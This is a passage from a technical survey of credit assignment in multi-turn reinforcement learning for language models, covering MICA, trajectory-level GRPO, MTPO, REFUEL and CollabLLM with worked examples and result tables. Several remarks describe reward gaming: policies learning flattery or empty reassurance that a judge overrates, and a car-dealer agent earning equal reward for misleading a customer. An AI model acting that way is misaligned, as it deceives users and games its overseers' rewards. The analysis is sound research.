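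Sources differ on whether the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* says it does. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses a potential to control the length of a model's output, recommends a fixed one because the standard result does not directly cover a potential that changes with the policy. Both positions can be right, because the proof for changing potentials requires the bonus to have a particular form.

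MICA's whole reward is the decrease in distance, so there is no separate ordinary reward to add a bonus to. At γ = 1, however, it can be split into an ordinary reward and a bonus. The ordinary reward is −φ_T, given once at the end, and the potential is −φ at every state except the last, where it is zero. Adding the resulting bonus to the ordinary reward gives φₜ₋₁ − φₜ on every turn, which is the incremental distance reward. The guarantee then applies, and the per-turn scores only spread a single score for the conversation's ending across the turns. At γ = 0.95 the reward no longer splits this way, because MICA omits the discount from the difference, and this is why its policy favors early relief.

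The guarantee also depends on passing credit from later turns back to earlier replies. If the developer trains each reply only on its own score, the potentials don't cancel, and the policy learns to maximise the next state's potential. In the example above, it would learn to reassure the user and avoid the painful question. Wan and colleagues' curiosity reward is also a potential difference, with the accuracy of the model's belief as the potential, and they added it to the reward at the end of the conversation. With full returns, the model learns sooner that questions raise the final reward, but the curiosity reward can't make it ask more of them than the final reward justifies. For the same reason, the curiosity reward can't correct a final reward that favours flattery.

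Many per-turn rewards are not potential differences, including the search rubric of Wei and colleagues. A useful, correctly formatted search earns 0.3 the first time, 0.2 the second and 0.1 the third. An agent that has already found the answer could gain 0.2 by searching again if the judge counts the repeated results as helpful. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes. The rubric still seems to have worked, as the agent cut unnecessary searches early in training. Removing the search penalty made the number of searches excessive or erratic, and tripling the penalty reduced accuracy.

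### Two normalisations and their mixture

Zhang, Sun and colleagues turn the distances into advantages without a critic. They run each scenario four times and compute two numbers for every reply.

The *turn-level* advantage normalizes each return by subtracting the average return of the four conversations at the same turn and dividing by their standard deviation. Each reply is compared only with replies at the same turn because returns rise systematically over a conversation, so a common average would favour late turns.

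To compute the *group-level* advantage, the researchers take the reply's own reward, subtract the mean reward over every turn of all four conversations, and divide by the standard deviation of those rewards. They pool the turns because immediate rewards show no clear trend across them. The final advantage is the average of the two advantages.

Applied to the two conversations above, with γ = 0.95 and a group of two instead of four, the method gives:

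| Reply | Own reward | Return | Turn-level | Group-level | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful question | −1 | 5.65 | +1.00 | −1.10 | −0.05 |
| Its follow-up | 7 | 7.00 | +1.00 | +1.61 | +1.31 |
| Reassurance | 2 | 2.95 | −1.00 | −0.08 | −0.54 |
| Its follow-up | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.42 | −0.71 |

Judged only by its own reward, the painful question is the worst of the four replies. The mixture barely changes it but lowers the reassurance, so the policy shifts towards the question.

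The table also shows a weakness of the turn-level advantage, which directly compares two follow-ups that answer different histories. The follow-up to the question earned 7 partly because the user was at a distance of 11 and had further to recover. An opening that upsets the user can therefore inflate the next reply's credit. Comparing replies to identical histories would fix this, but it requires the branching that made MT-GRPO so compute-intensive. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe their method as a practical proxy for that comparison.

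They also give a mathematical argument for mixing. Both advantages have a variance of 1 after normalisation, so an equal mixture has a variance of (1 + c)/2, where c is their covariance. If the two are uncorrelated, mixing halves the variance. This explains steadier training but doesn't show that the mixture points in a better direction, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

### What MICA achieved

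The EMPA test puts a model through 30 unpublished scenarios of up to 45 turns each. Its score combines how far the user's needs fell, how efficiently each turn contributed and how steadily the model stayed on course, all relative to the difficulty of the scenario. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained four models and averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | REINFORCE++, whole conversation | REINFORCE++, per turn | MICA |
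|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |

GRPO and the whole-conversation version of REINFORCE++, neither of which uses a critic, score a conversation by the sum of the same decreases in distance that MICA uses. Their objective is nearly the same as MICA's, so most of MICA's lead over them must come from how it divides credit among the turns.

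The per-turn version of REINFORCE++ normalises each turn's decrease in distance over the whole batch. The paper's description doesn't include a return, so each reply appears to train only on its own immediate reward. This version still beat both whole-conversation methods on every model. In this task, a precise signal about one turn was more useful than an imprecise one about the whole conversation.

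MICA's further gain of 5.9 points on Qwen3-32B could come from the longer horizon or from normalising within a scenario instead of across the batch. An ablation on the two smallest models helps separate these effects. Immediate rewards normalised within a scenario scored 38.5 on Qwen3-8B and 50.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, only slightly above the batch version. Mixing in the return raised the scores to 41.5 and 58.2, so most of the gain came from the return. The return alone scored 36.1 and 54.5, below the mixture on both models. Training was also less stable with immediate rewards alone, and some updates on Qwen2.5-7B were more than four times as large as any under the mixture.

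The researchers then varied the mixing weight α from 0 to 1 on Qwen2.5-7B, with five trials at each value, and counted how many of the 30 scenarios the model passed:

| α | Mean passes | Standard deviation | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (immediate reward only) | 8.0 | 2.55 | 26.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 0.71 | not reported |
| 1 (return only) | 8.4 | 0.55 | 32.3 |

The best results came with α between 0.5 and 0.7, but the averages are close together and the spread at α = 0 is wide. There is stronger evidence that adding the return made results much more consistent. Conversations also grew longer as α rose, including in passed scenarios, which the researchers interpret as more sustained support.

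These ablations are noisier than their error bars indicate. The immediate-reward setting passed 6.0 scenarios in the earlier comparison and 8.0 in the sweep. A return-only setting on Qwen3-8B scored 36.1 in one table and 34.0 in another that seems to describe the same setup. Gaps of two or three points are therefore weak evidence, but the gap of about 10 points between MICA and GRPO on Qwen3-32B is much stronger evidence.

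### Language models as user and judge

In MICA's training, one instance of Qwen3-235B plays the user and another acts as the judge. In the EMPA test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro takes both roles. The gains therefore carried over to a different simulator and judge, but training and testing use the same definition of support. MICA raised Qwen3-32B's score by only 1.7 points on each of two benchmarks outside EMPA.

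To check whether the choice of judge mattered, Zhang, Sun and colleagues also trained with two other judges, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7. The final EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points for any model. When the judges rated the same replies, they agreed closely on which needs a reply had met but differed on how much it had met them. This shows that several language models judge support similarly, but not whether people in distress would agree with them. Neither paper tests the trained models on human users.

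The judging also takes a lot of compute. For the smaller models, Qwen3-235B needed about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors to score the conversations from a single training step. The researchers consider MICA's dependence on such detailed feedback its main limitation.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues tested whether EMPA's scoring rewards empty sympathy. They replaced 98 replies with platitudes, generic motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of cases and rose in about 15%. Those replacements were written in advance, whereas a policy in training can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

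A sample conversation from the MICA-trained model suggests that the marks can vary very little. A user celebrates learning to parallel park, and the model responds with praise for twelve turns. The judge gives eleven of the twelve replies the same mark, one point on each of the three needs.

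## Rewarding the conversation as a whole

A developer can also skip the per-turn scores and judge only the finished conversation, which makes the reward much easier to design. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* that training an agent to answer research questions requires only questions with known answers and a reliable way to check the final answer. Nobody needs to know which searches were useful, but the training algorithm must still divide the credit among the replies.

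### One advantage for every token

The full record of a conversation, with its replies, user messages and tool outputs, is a *trajectory*. Trajectory-level GRPO, the simplest way to divide the credit, works as follows:

1. The policy holds several conversations from the same opening, often 4 to 16.
2. A scorer gives each finished conversation one reward, R.
3. The algorithm turns R into the conversation's advantage, A, with the same formula that GRPO uses for single responses.
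4. The algorithm applies A to every token that the policy wrote in that conversation.

*PBSD* (2026), a paper on search agents, writes out the resulting update. Without the clipping that limits the size of each step, it is

update ≈ average over conversations i of [ Aᵢ · Σₜ Σₖ ∇ log π(token k of reply t | everything before it) ]

Each ∇ log π term is the change to the network that would make one token more likely. The advantage Aᵢ is outside both sums, so it is the same for every reply in the conversation. The GRPO baseline in the MICA experiments worked this way.

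This method also sets the training horizon at the end of the conversation. It trains each reply on the final score, which includes the reply's effects on all later turns, with no discount for delay. Carlsmith would call the span from a reply to the end of the conversation that reply's incentivized episode. A user's return the next day counts only if the developer's score measures it.

If a conversation's score depends only on the last answer, an early reply counts only for its effect on that answer, and a user's irritation halfway through is not counted.

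### How open libraries implement it

TRL is Hugging Face's open training library. According to its guide, *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the trainer generates a reply, runs any tool call in it, adds the result to the conversation and generates again. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools or when the replies and tool results together reach a length limit. The trainer then reads a single reward from the environment. Slides from a 2026 conference talk on TRL, *From Responses To Trajectories*, show a mask that restricts training to the tokens the model wrote.

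VeRL, another widely used library, computes one normalised score per conversation in its GRPO routine and copies it to every token the policy wrote. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained with VeRL in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, using 16 attempts per task and likewise excluding the environment's output from the update.

The TRL guide also advises developers to check the final state rather than the path. In Hugging Face's experiments with Wordle and Sudoku, a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise gave a cleaner signal than partial credit. The guide gives no numbers, and the advice may not carry over to harder tasks. In Wei and colleagues' search experiment, GRPO with only a final reward failed completely, perhaps because the model succeeded too rarely at first to learn.

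*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a common variant that weights the group average by length, counting a conversation's reward once for each of its turns before normalising. Suppose one conversation succeeds in eight turns and another fails in two. The plain average reward is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The length-weighted average is 0.8, and the advantages become +0.5 and −2. If the two-turn conversation had succeeded and the eight-turn one had failed, the advantages would have been +2 and −0.5. A long success therefore earns much less credit per token than a short one. The paper calls this variant MT-GRPO, a name Wei and colleagues gave to a quite different method.

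### A good reply with a negative advantage

In the job-application example, reply A earned 0.7 and led to an average of 0.4 on the second turn, while reply B earned 0.5 and led to an average of 0.9. Suppose now that the second reply can be good or poor with equal probability, and that it scores 0.1 above or below the average for its situation. If the policy holds one conversation of each kind, the totals average 1.25:

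| First reply | Second reply | Total | Shared advantage | Second reply's advantage with its own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 1.2 | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| A | poor | 1.0 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| B | good | 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.1 |
| B | poor | 1.3 | +0.05 | −0.1 |

The table leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would rescale every entry in the shared column by the same factor. The first replies get the right credit, with A averaging −0.15 and B averaging +0.15, the same advantages as with γ = 1 earlier.

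The credit given to the second replies looks wrong. The good reply after A gets an advantage of −0.05, so training on that conversation makes it less likely, while the poor reply after B gets +0.05 and becomes more likely. The shared advantage mostly reflects which first reply the policy happened to give, and the second reply had no influence over that.

The comparison is still right on average. After A, training pushes the good reply's probability down a little and the poor reply's down a lot. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the good reply gains overall. Let z be the network's raw score for the good reply minus its raw score for the poor one, so that a higher z makes the good reply more likely. When the two replies are equally likely, sampling the good one changes z by half its advantage, and sampling the poor one changes z by minus half its advantage. After A, the two possible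 changes are −0.025 and +0.125, which average +0.05. After B, they are +0.125 and −0.025, with the same average. In general, subtracting the same number from the advantages of all the replies to one history does not change the average update.

However, the individual updates are noisy. Half of them go in the wrong direction, and they have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.075. It takes about nine samples from the same situation to reduce the standard error to half the mean.

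The fix is to give each second-turn state its own baseline, 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B, and subtract it from the second turn's reward. The good reply then gets +0.1 and the poor reply −0.1 in both situations, as in the last column. Every sample now moves z by +0.05, so the noise disappears. In a real conversation some noise would remain, because the user can react differently to the same reply.

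The noise grows with the length of the conversation. If the scores of ten replies vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the other nine add a standard deviation of 0.3 to the score that trains the tenth. A real group also contains only a few conversations, so the group average varies. If three of four conversations happen to open with B, the average is higher and every reply after A looks worse.

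*RTPO* (2026) argues that a trajectory's advantage is not a valid signal for a single turn unless the conversations being compared share the same state at that turn. This is right for any one conversation but too strong as a general claim, because the effects of other turns cancel over enough samples. In practice, the difficulty is collecting enough samples. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) identifies routine turns, where the choice of action hardly affects the outcome, as particularly wasteful. These turns still get the full shared advantage, which adds variance to the update without adding any expected signal.

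A developer can estimate a state's baseline by sampling several replies from the same history, which takes a lot of compute in Wei and colleagues' MT-GRPO, or by training a critic to predict it. Other methods, such as *AgentOPSD* (2026), keep the single outcome reward and estimate each turn's share of it.

### Preferences between two whole conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with a comparison, as RLHF does for single replies. A rater reads two finished conversations that started from the same prompt and picks the better one.

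Some researchers argue that comparing single replies can mislead. A car dealer's very high opening price may look like a mistake, but it can be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. Similarly, a rater can't tell whether a clarifying question is better than a direct answer without reading how the user responds and what the assistant does with the response.

Standard RLHF converts comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that y beats y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). No set of scores can represent a rater who usually prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *Multi-turn preference optimization* (MTPO), by Shani and colleagues, avoids this limit by using a preference model that reads both conversations and directly outputs the probability that the first is better.

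MTPO has no reward to maximise, so it looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game between two policies. The policy trains against itself. The Q-value of a reply is the probability that the finished conversation will beat another conversation by the same policy, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model on this turn and later ones. The other conversation starts from the opening rather than the current turn, so even the best available reply has a low Q-value after a bad start.

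With exact Q-values, one step of training changes the probability of reply y to history x as follows:

π_new(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x)^(αη) · π_old(y|x)^(1−αη) · exp(η · Q(x, y))

Here μ is the reference model, α sets the strength of the penalty and η is the learning rate. The first two factors keep the policy close to the reference and to its previous version, and the third raises the probability of replies with higher Q-values. If two replies are equally likely under both the reference model and the previous policy, and have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.4, a step with η = 1 moves them from 50% each to about 55% and 45%.

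Shani and colleagues prove that these steps bring the policy to the equilibrium. Their bound on the policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps and grows with the number of turns. The proof covers a setting small enough to store a probability for every reply to every history, so the guarantee does not extend to language models.

The version for language models is an approximation. The policy holds two conversations from each opening, and the preference model, trained in advance, compares them. As in PPO, a critic supplies the advantages, but it outputs one value per turn instead of one per token because the theory treats a whole reply as a single action. To the extent that the critic's predictions are accurate, they serve the same purpose as the separate baselines of 0.4 and 0.9 in the example.

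### A teacher and a car dealer

In Education Dialogue, the first of two test environments, a teacher explains a topic to a student without knowing how the student likes to learn. Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations of roughly 10 to 15 turns, and the researchers fine-tuned two small T5 language models on them, one as the teacher and one as the student. Gemini then compared pairs of new conversations, with instructions to favour clear, enthusiastic teaching and a student who feels free to ask questions. The researchers trained the preference model on these labels, then improved the teacher with reinforcement learning.

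For comparison, the researchers also trained teachers on single-turn preferences, where a judge compared two candidate replies at each turn. In one version, the judge compared the replies by their expected effect on the conversation. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation from each reply to its end, and the judge compared the results. They used each set of labels for both ordinary RLHF and Nash-MD, a single-turn algorithm that also seeks an equilibrium.

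The table shows each multi-turn method's win rate against each opponent, in per cent. MTPO-τ is a variant that generates its training conversations with a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The judge was Flan-T5 XL, and every comparison used 1,600 conversations for each of three training runs.

| Opponent | Multi-turn RLHF | MTPO | MTPO-τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model without RL | 78.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
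| RLHF, judge predicts the effect | 60.1 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| RLHF, judge reads the continuations | 59.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Nash-MD, judge predicts the effect | 67.2 | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| Nash-MD, judge reads the continuations | 55.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | – | 56.7 | 58.8 |

The multi-turn methods beat every single-turn baseline, including policies trained on labels based on full continuations. Those labels already reflect everything that follows a reply, so horizon alone can't explain the result. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date as the policy changes. They add that comparing two replies to the same history doesn't show how that whole path compares with others. Jiang and colleagues' sales system addresses the first problem by refitting its Q-values after each round.

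MTPO-τ did even better with Gemini Ultra as judge. At 770 million parameters, it beat single-turn RLHF in 72% of comparisons and multi-turn RLHF in 71%. At 3 billion parameters, it beat multi-turn RLHF in 86% and single-turn RLHF in 93% or 95% (the two published figures differ). Gemini also supplied the training preferences, so these results measure how well each method learned Gemini's preferences. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that this was the aim of the experiment. They also note that their models were small and that a language model played the student.

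The second environment, Car Dealer, uses the sale price as an explicit reward. A T5 model with 770 million parameters sells to a simulated customer, and another model extracts the price from the finished conversation. With access to true prices, ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average of 58.4. MTPO, which learned only from comparisons based on those prices, reached 57.1. When MTPO and multi-turn RLHF instead relied on models trained on a fixed set of preferences, they reached 58.6 and 53.2, respectively. Each average has a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.3 over five runs. Comparisons between whole conversations therefore gave the policy nearly all the information it needed, at least in this simple setting.

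The RLHF result is surprising because the preferences came from a Bradley–Terry model, which is the form that RLHF's reward model assumes. Shani and colleagues suggest that a direct preference model may generalise better. The sale price also doesn't reflect how the dealer obtained it, so misleading the customer would earn the same reward as bargaining honestly if the price were the same.

### Users who change their minds

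Few conversations end in a sale or another outcome that a program can check. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) builds conversations with checkable answers by working backwards from a question whose answer is known. The original question becomes the user's last request. A language model writes the earlier turns, in which the user reveals details gradually, gives a wrong detail and corrects it, or starts with a related task before switching. The checker for the original question can still score the final answer.

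Strong models do worse in these conversations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99.0% on the original questions and 80.5% after six changes. Conversation length did not cause the drop, at least for GPT-5.1. That model scored 87.0% in four-turn conversations, 87.5% with three added turns that changed nothing, and 82.0% when the three added turns made new changes.

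In a preliminary experiment, Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on such conversations with trajectory-level GRPO for fewer than 50 steps. The reward treated the whole conversation as correct if the final answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 76.0% on the evolving conversations and from 94.0% to 95.0% on the original questions. If this test used 200 problems, as the paper's main GSM8K tests did, the two scores on the evolving conversations each have a standard error of about 3 points, and the 12-point gain is unlikely to be chance.

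The experiment shows that a single reward at the end can teach a small model to keep track of a changing request, but it is weak evidence about long-horizon credit assignment. By default, the simulator writes the user's messages from a script fixed before the conversation starts, so the assistant's replies can't change what the user says next. An early reply affects the final answer only as text that the model rereads. The whole gain could therefore come from better final replies, which training on the last turn alone might also have produced. Tack and colleagues did not compare the method with per-turn rewards.

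### More success, but not better steps

Zhu, Jin and colleagues looked beyond the success rate to find out what this kind of training improves. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO and one outcome reward per attempt on four tasks: FrozenLake, a grid-navigation puzzle; DeepCoder-MT, in which the model submits a program, reads the test results and revises it; BFCL, a test of tool use; and InterCode-SQL, which involves database queries. They then varied the number of turns the model could take and stated the limit in the prompt. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts by Qwen3-8B succeeded, in per cent:

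| Task | Turn limit | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% of maximum | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| FrozenLake | maximum | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% of maximum | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | maximum | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL | 25% of maximum | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| BFCL | maximum | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% of maximum | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
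| InterCode-SQL | maximum | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

GRPO improved performance on every task when the model had its full number of turns and reduced it on every task when the model had a quarter as many. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks become impossible under a short turn limit. The programming and database tasks remain possible because a single correct submission solves them, but the programming score still fell by 11 points.

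To compare single steps, Zhu and colleagues gave the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B the same intermediate states and sampled 16 actions from each. They measured action quality exactly on FrozenLake and by the share of tests passed on DeepCoder-MT. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for a whole attempt rose by 0.331 while the average quality of a single step fell by 0.097.

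The trained model was better than the untrained model at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error just before the state, its actions were better in 65.7% of cases on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. From such a state, it succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake attempts, against 38.6% for the untrained model, and in 38.5% of DeepCoder-MT attempts, against 22.9%. Its advantage appeared mainly late in an attempt, and early on it was often slightly worse.

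The trained model achieved this with ordinary actions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost the same probability as its own, but whole successful attempts were far more likely under the trained model. Zhu and colleagues infer that training makes the model more reliable at combining ordinary steps into a long, successful sequence.

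The shared advantage may explain the weaker early steps. If a program fails its tests on the first submission and passes on the third, the faulty first version gets the same positive credit as the fix. But such errors in credit should cancel on average if a better first submission makes success more likely, as in the example with A and B. When the model can nearly always recover, a better first submission barely changes the final score, so even perfect credit assignment would give little reason to improve it.

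The experiments mostly support this second explanation. Zhu and colleagues tried two methods that assign credit more finely, PPO with a critic and GiGPO, which compares steps taken from identical states. At a quarter of the turn limit on FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B scored 38.5% with PPO and 38.4% with GiGPO, against 28.7% with GRPO. On BFCL the three scores were 4.2%, 3.4% and 2.5%, so the finer methods hardly helped. Few states recur exactly in realistic tasks, and reliable judgments of single steps are hard to obtain. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model the researchers used as a judge, did not give consistently useful step scores.

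*BudgetMix* makes a simpler change that worked on all four tasks and kept the shared advantage. It draws a turn limit at random for each group of attempts, from 10% to 100% of the maximum, and gives no reward to attempts that exceed it. Averaged over both model sizes and all three algorithms, this raised success by 7.5 points at a quarter of the maximum, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters, with no loss at the maximum. The quality of single steps stayed level or improved slightly during training. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in the reward, which had not penalized wasted turns.

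These agents received tool outputs, such as test results, rather than replies from a person, who might lose patience when an attempt fails. An assistant that needs two corrections from the user before it writes the right letter earns the same final score as one that gets it right the first time, unless the score also counts the user's effort.

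## Estimating what each turn contributed to later outcomes

Trajectory-level training gives every reply in a conversation the same credit, and that credit gets noisier as the number of turns grows. Scoring each reply separately would remove much of the noise, but the score has to include the reply's effects on later turns, or the horizon shrinks to one turn. The Q-value, the expected return after a particular reply, is such a score. Developers can't observe it directly, but they can estimate it by continuing the conversation from two alternative replies and comparing the endings, simulating the next few turns, fitting a model to logged conversations, or training a critic alongside the policy. MICA accounted for later turns by adding up a judge's scores for them. The methods below can work from a single score for the whole conversation instead.

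### Two conversations from one history

REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues designed, collects its training data in four steps:

1. The policy holds a conversation of one to five turns with a simulated user.
2. The developer picks one of the turns at random and goes back to the history just before the policy's reply.
3. The policy writes another reply to that history, and the conversation continues from there to the same length.
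4. A reward model scores both finished conversations.

Two conversations share the history s, continue with different replies y and y′, and end with final scores R and R′. The Q-value Q(s, y) is defined as the average of R over everything that could happen after y, and Q(s, y′) is the same average of R′ after y′. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so R − R′ is an unbiased estimate of Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′). The estimate from one pair can be far off because the simulated user may react differently each time, but the errors average out over many pairs.

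In the job-application example, suppose the policy opens one conversation with reply A and the other with reply B. The conversation with A totals 1.0 or 1.2, depending on the second reply, and the one with B totals 1.3 or 1.5. B's total is therefore higher by 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.5, and the four combinations are equally likely. The average is 0.3, which equals the difference between the Q-values, 1.1 for A and 1.4 for B.

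Branching at the second turn removes the noise in the shared advantage. After A, the good second reply leads to a total of 1.2 and the poor one to 1.0. After B, the totals are 1.5 and 1.3. The good reply's total is 0.2 higher in both cases, because the two branches being compared share the same first reply and its score cancels.

### The regression

Gao and colleagues start from the same kind of target as MTPO, a policy that raises the Q-value of its replies without moving far from its previous version. The ideal update is

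π_new(y|s) = π_old(y|s) · exp(η · Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

where η sets the size of the step and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(s) is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it, and many methods train a critic to approximate it. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for y′ from the one for y removes it:

(1/η) · [ log(π_new(y|s) / π_old(y|s)) − log(π_new(y′|s) / π_old(y′|s)) ] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

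REFUEL replaces the right-hand side with R − R′ and trains the policy to minimise the squared gap between the two sides. Squared-error regression converges to the average of its targets, so with enough pairs the left-hand side approaches the true difference in Q-values. The bracket has the same form as the one in the DPO loss, but DPO uses only which reply won, and REFUEL also uses the margin. In the example, with η = 1, a margin of 0.3 would move the policy from an even split to about 57% B and 43% A.

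This design saves memory because it needs no critic. It also needs far fewer conversations than MT-GRPO, which branches at every turn, but it assigns credit to only one turn per pair.

Gao and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, at least one of the resulting policies comes close to any comparison policy that the training data covers. The remaining gap is of order

H · √(1/T) + H · √(Cₛ · C_y · ε)

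H is the number of turns and ε is the regression's average squared error. Cₛ and C_y measure how much more often the comparison policy reaches certain histories or writes certain replies than the policies in training do. If a good strategy begins with a reply that the policy almost never writes, C_y is very large and the guarantee is weak. So the method can favour clarifying questions only if the policy sometimes asks them.

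### What the longer horizon added

REFUEL uses the same regression as REBEL, one of the algorithms in the covariate-shift experiment. This allows a fairly clean comparison of two changes, the source of the histories and the horizon. The table gives the percentage of wins against the original Llama-3-8B-it, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Histories | Which replies get credit | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
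|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recorded | last reply only | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| recorded | any turn, for the final score | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| policy's own | last reply only | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| policy's own | any turn, for the final score (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each change adds between 2 and 3 points, and together they add about 5. The longer horizon also helped with recorded histories, by 5.9 points under RLOO and 1.1 under DPO. Each gap alone is again close to the noise, so the best evidence is that all four comparisons differ in the same direction. Gao and colleagues conclude that training on the policy's own histories consistently beats training on recorded ones. Their RLOO results are an exception, since recorded histories with the long horizon averaged 50.2%, while the policy's own histories with credit for only the last reply averaged 48.0%.

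The paper also reports that its 8-billion-parameter model overtakes Llama-3.1-70B-it after the third turn. The smaller model's win rate was 57.2% at turn 4 and 58.6% at turn 5, compared with 53.0% and 55.4% for the larger model. These gaps are within the noise, and the larger model was well ahead on the first two turns.

In the second experiment, where the user's questions come from a dataset, an early reply can affect later turns only by being part of the policy's context. REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons on the first experiment's dataset, compared with 73.4% for REBEL with credit for the last reply only. On Anthropic's dataset, the figures were 82.8% and 80.2%. Combining the long horizon with recorded histories produced win rates of 34.4% under REBEL and 33.3% under RLOO on the first of these datasets, well below the 50% that an unchanged model would score. A longer horizon therefore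 doesn't reliably help if the policy trains on conversations it didn't generate.

### When two branches are comparable

A language model can return to an earlier point in a conversation by rereading the earlier transcript. According to Zhang, comparing two branches from that point measures a reply's effect only if both start from the same effective state and share the same later policy, horizon and scorer. The result applies only to that set-up, since a different later policy could make the same reply more or less valuable.

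The transcript does not always capture the whole state. If an agent has deleted a file, for example, the developer must restore the environment as well as the earlier text. The model's internal values may also differ slightly, because reprocessing the text is not numerically identical to resuming the original computation. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much the results vary on their own.

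REFUEL's method needs a simulated user because a real user can't forget the reply they have just read. A simulated user that works only from the transcript can restart from any point in the conversation. The method's estimates are unbiased for the simulated user but may be wrong for real users.

### Simulating only the next few turns

Continuing every conversation to its end is expensive. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, limit the continuation to a window of w turns. They score a reply y to a history s by

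MR(s, y) = E[ R*(s, y, the next w turns) ]

and call this the *multiturn-aware reward*. R* is a score for the whole conversation up to that point and has three parts:

- how well the result so far meets the user's goal, for example whether the code passes its tests
- a penalty of at most 1 for the amount of text that the user has to read and write
- a mark from 0 to 1, from a language-model judge, for qualities such as engagement

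GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It is given the goal but reveals it only through conversation. The researchers either use the scores to rank alternative replies at each turn and run ordinary DPO on the resulting pairs, or use the scores as rewards for PPO. They tried both on Llama-3.1-8B.

One of their examples resembles the clarifying question about the job application. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. Another first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three simulated turns included, the question scored much higher, because the user's answers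 led to a correct program.

Wu and colleagues tested the trained models with simulated users on three tasks. The strongest baseline was the untrained model with a prompt that told it to ask follow-up questions. The last column uses online DPO, in which the policy generates new replies during training:

| Task and measure | Untrained | Untrained, prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
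| Programming, tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics, correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, average of the three tasks | 37.3 | 47.2 | 68.0 |

The headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is an average of relative gains over the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points, and the model still fails most of the programming and mathematics tasks. Interactivity rose much more, but a language model judged it, and the training reward also included a judge's score for engagement, so part of that gain could come from learning what such judges score highly.

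An ablation on document editing varied only how many later turns the reward included, keeping its three parts the same. Including no later turns (w = 0) did worse than including one to three. Longer windows generally did better, and the researchers consider two turns a good balance between performance and cost.

Training on simulated conversations also changed behaviour outside the training tasks. On a set of questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, the model trained on programming asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. It asked more often in general and became only partly better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones.

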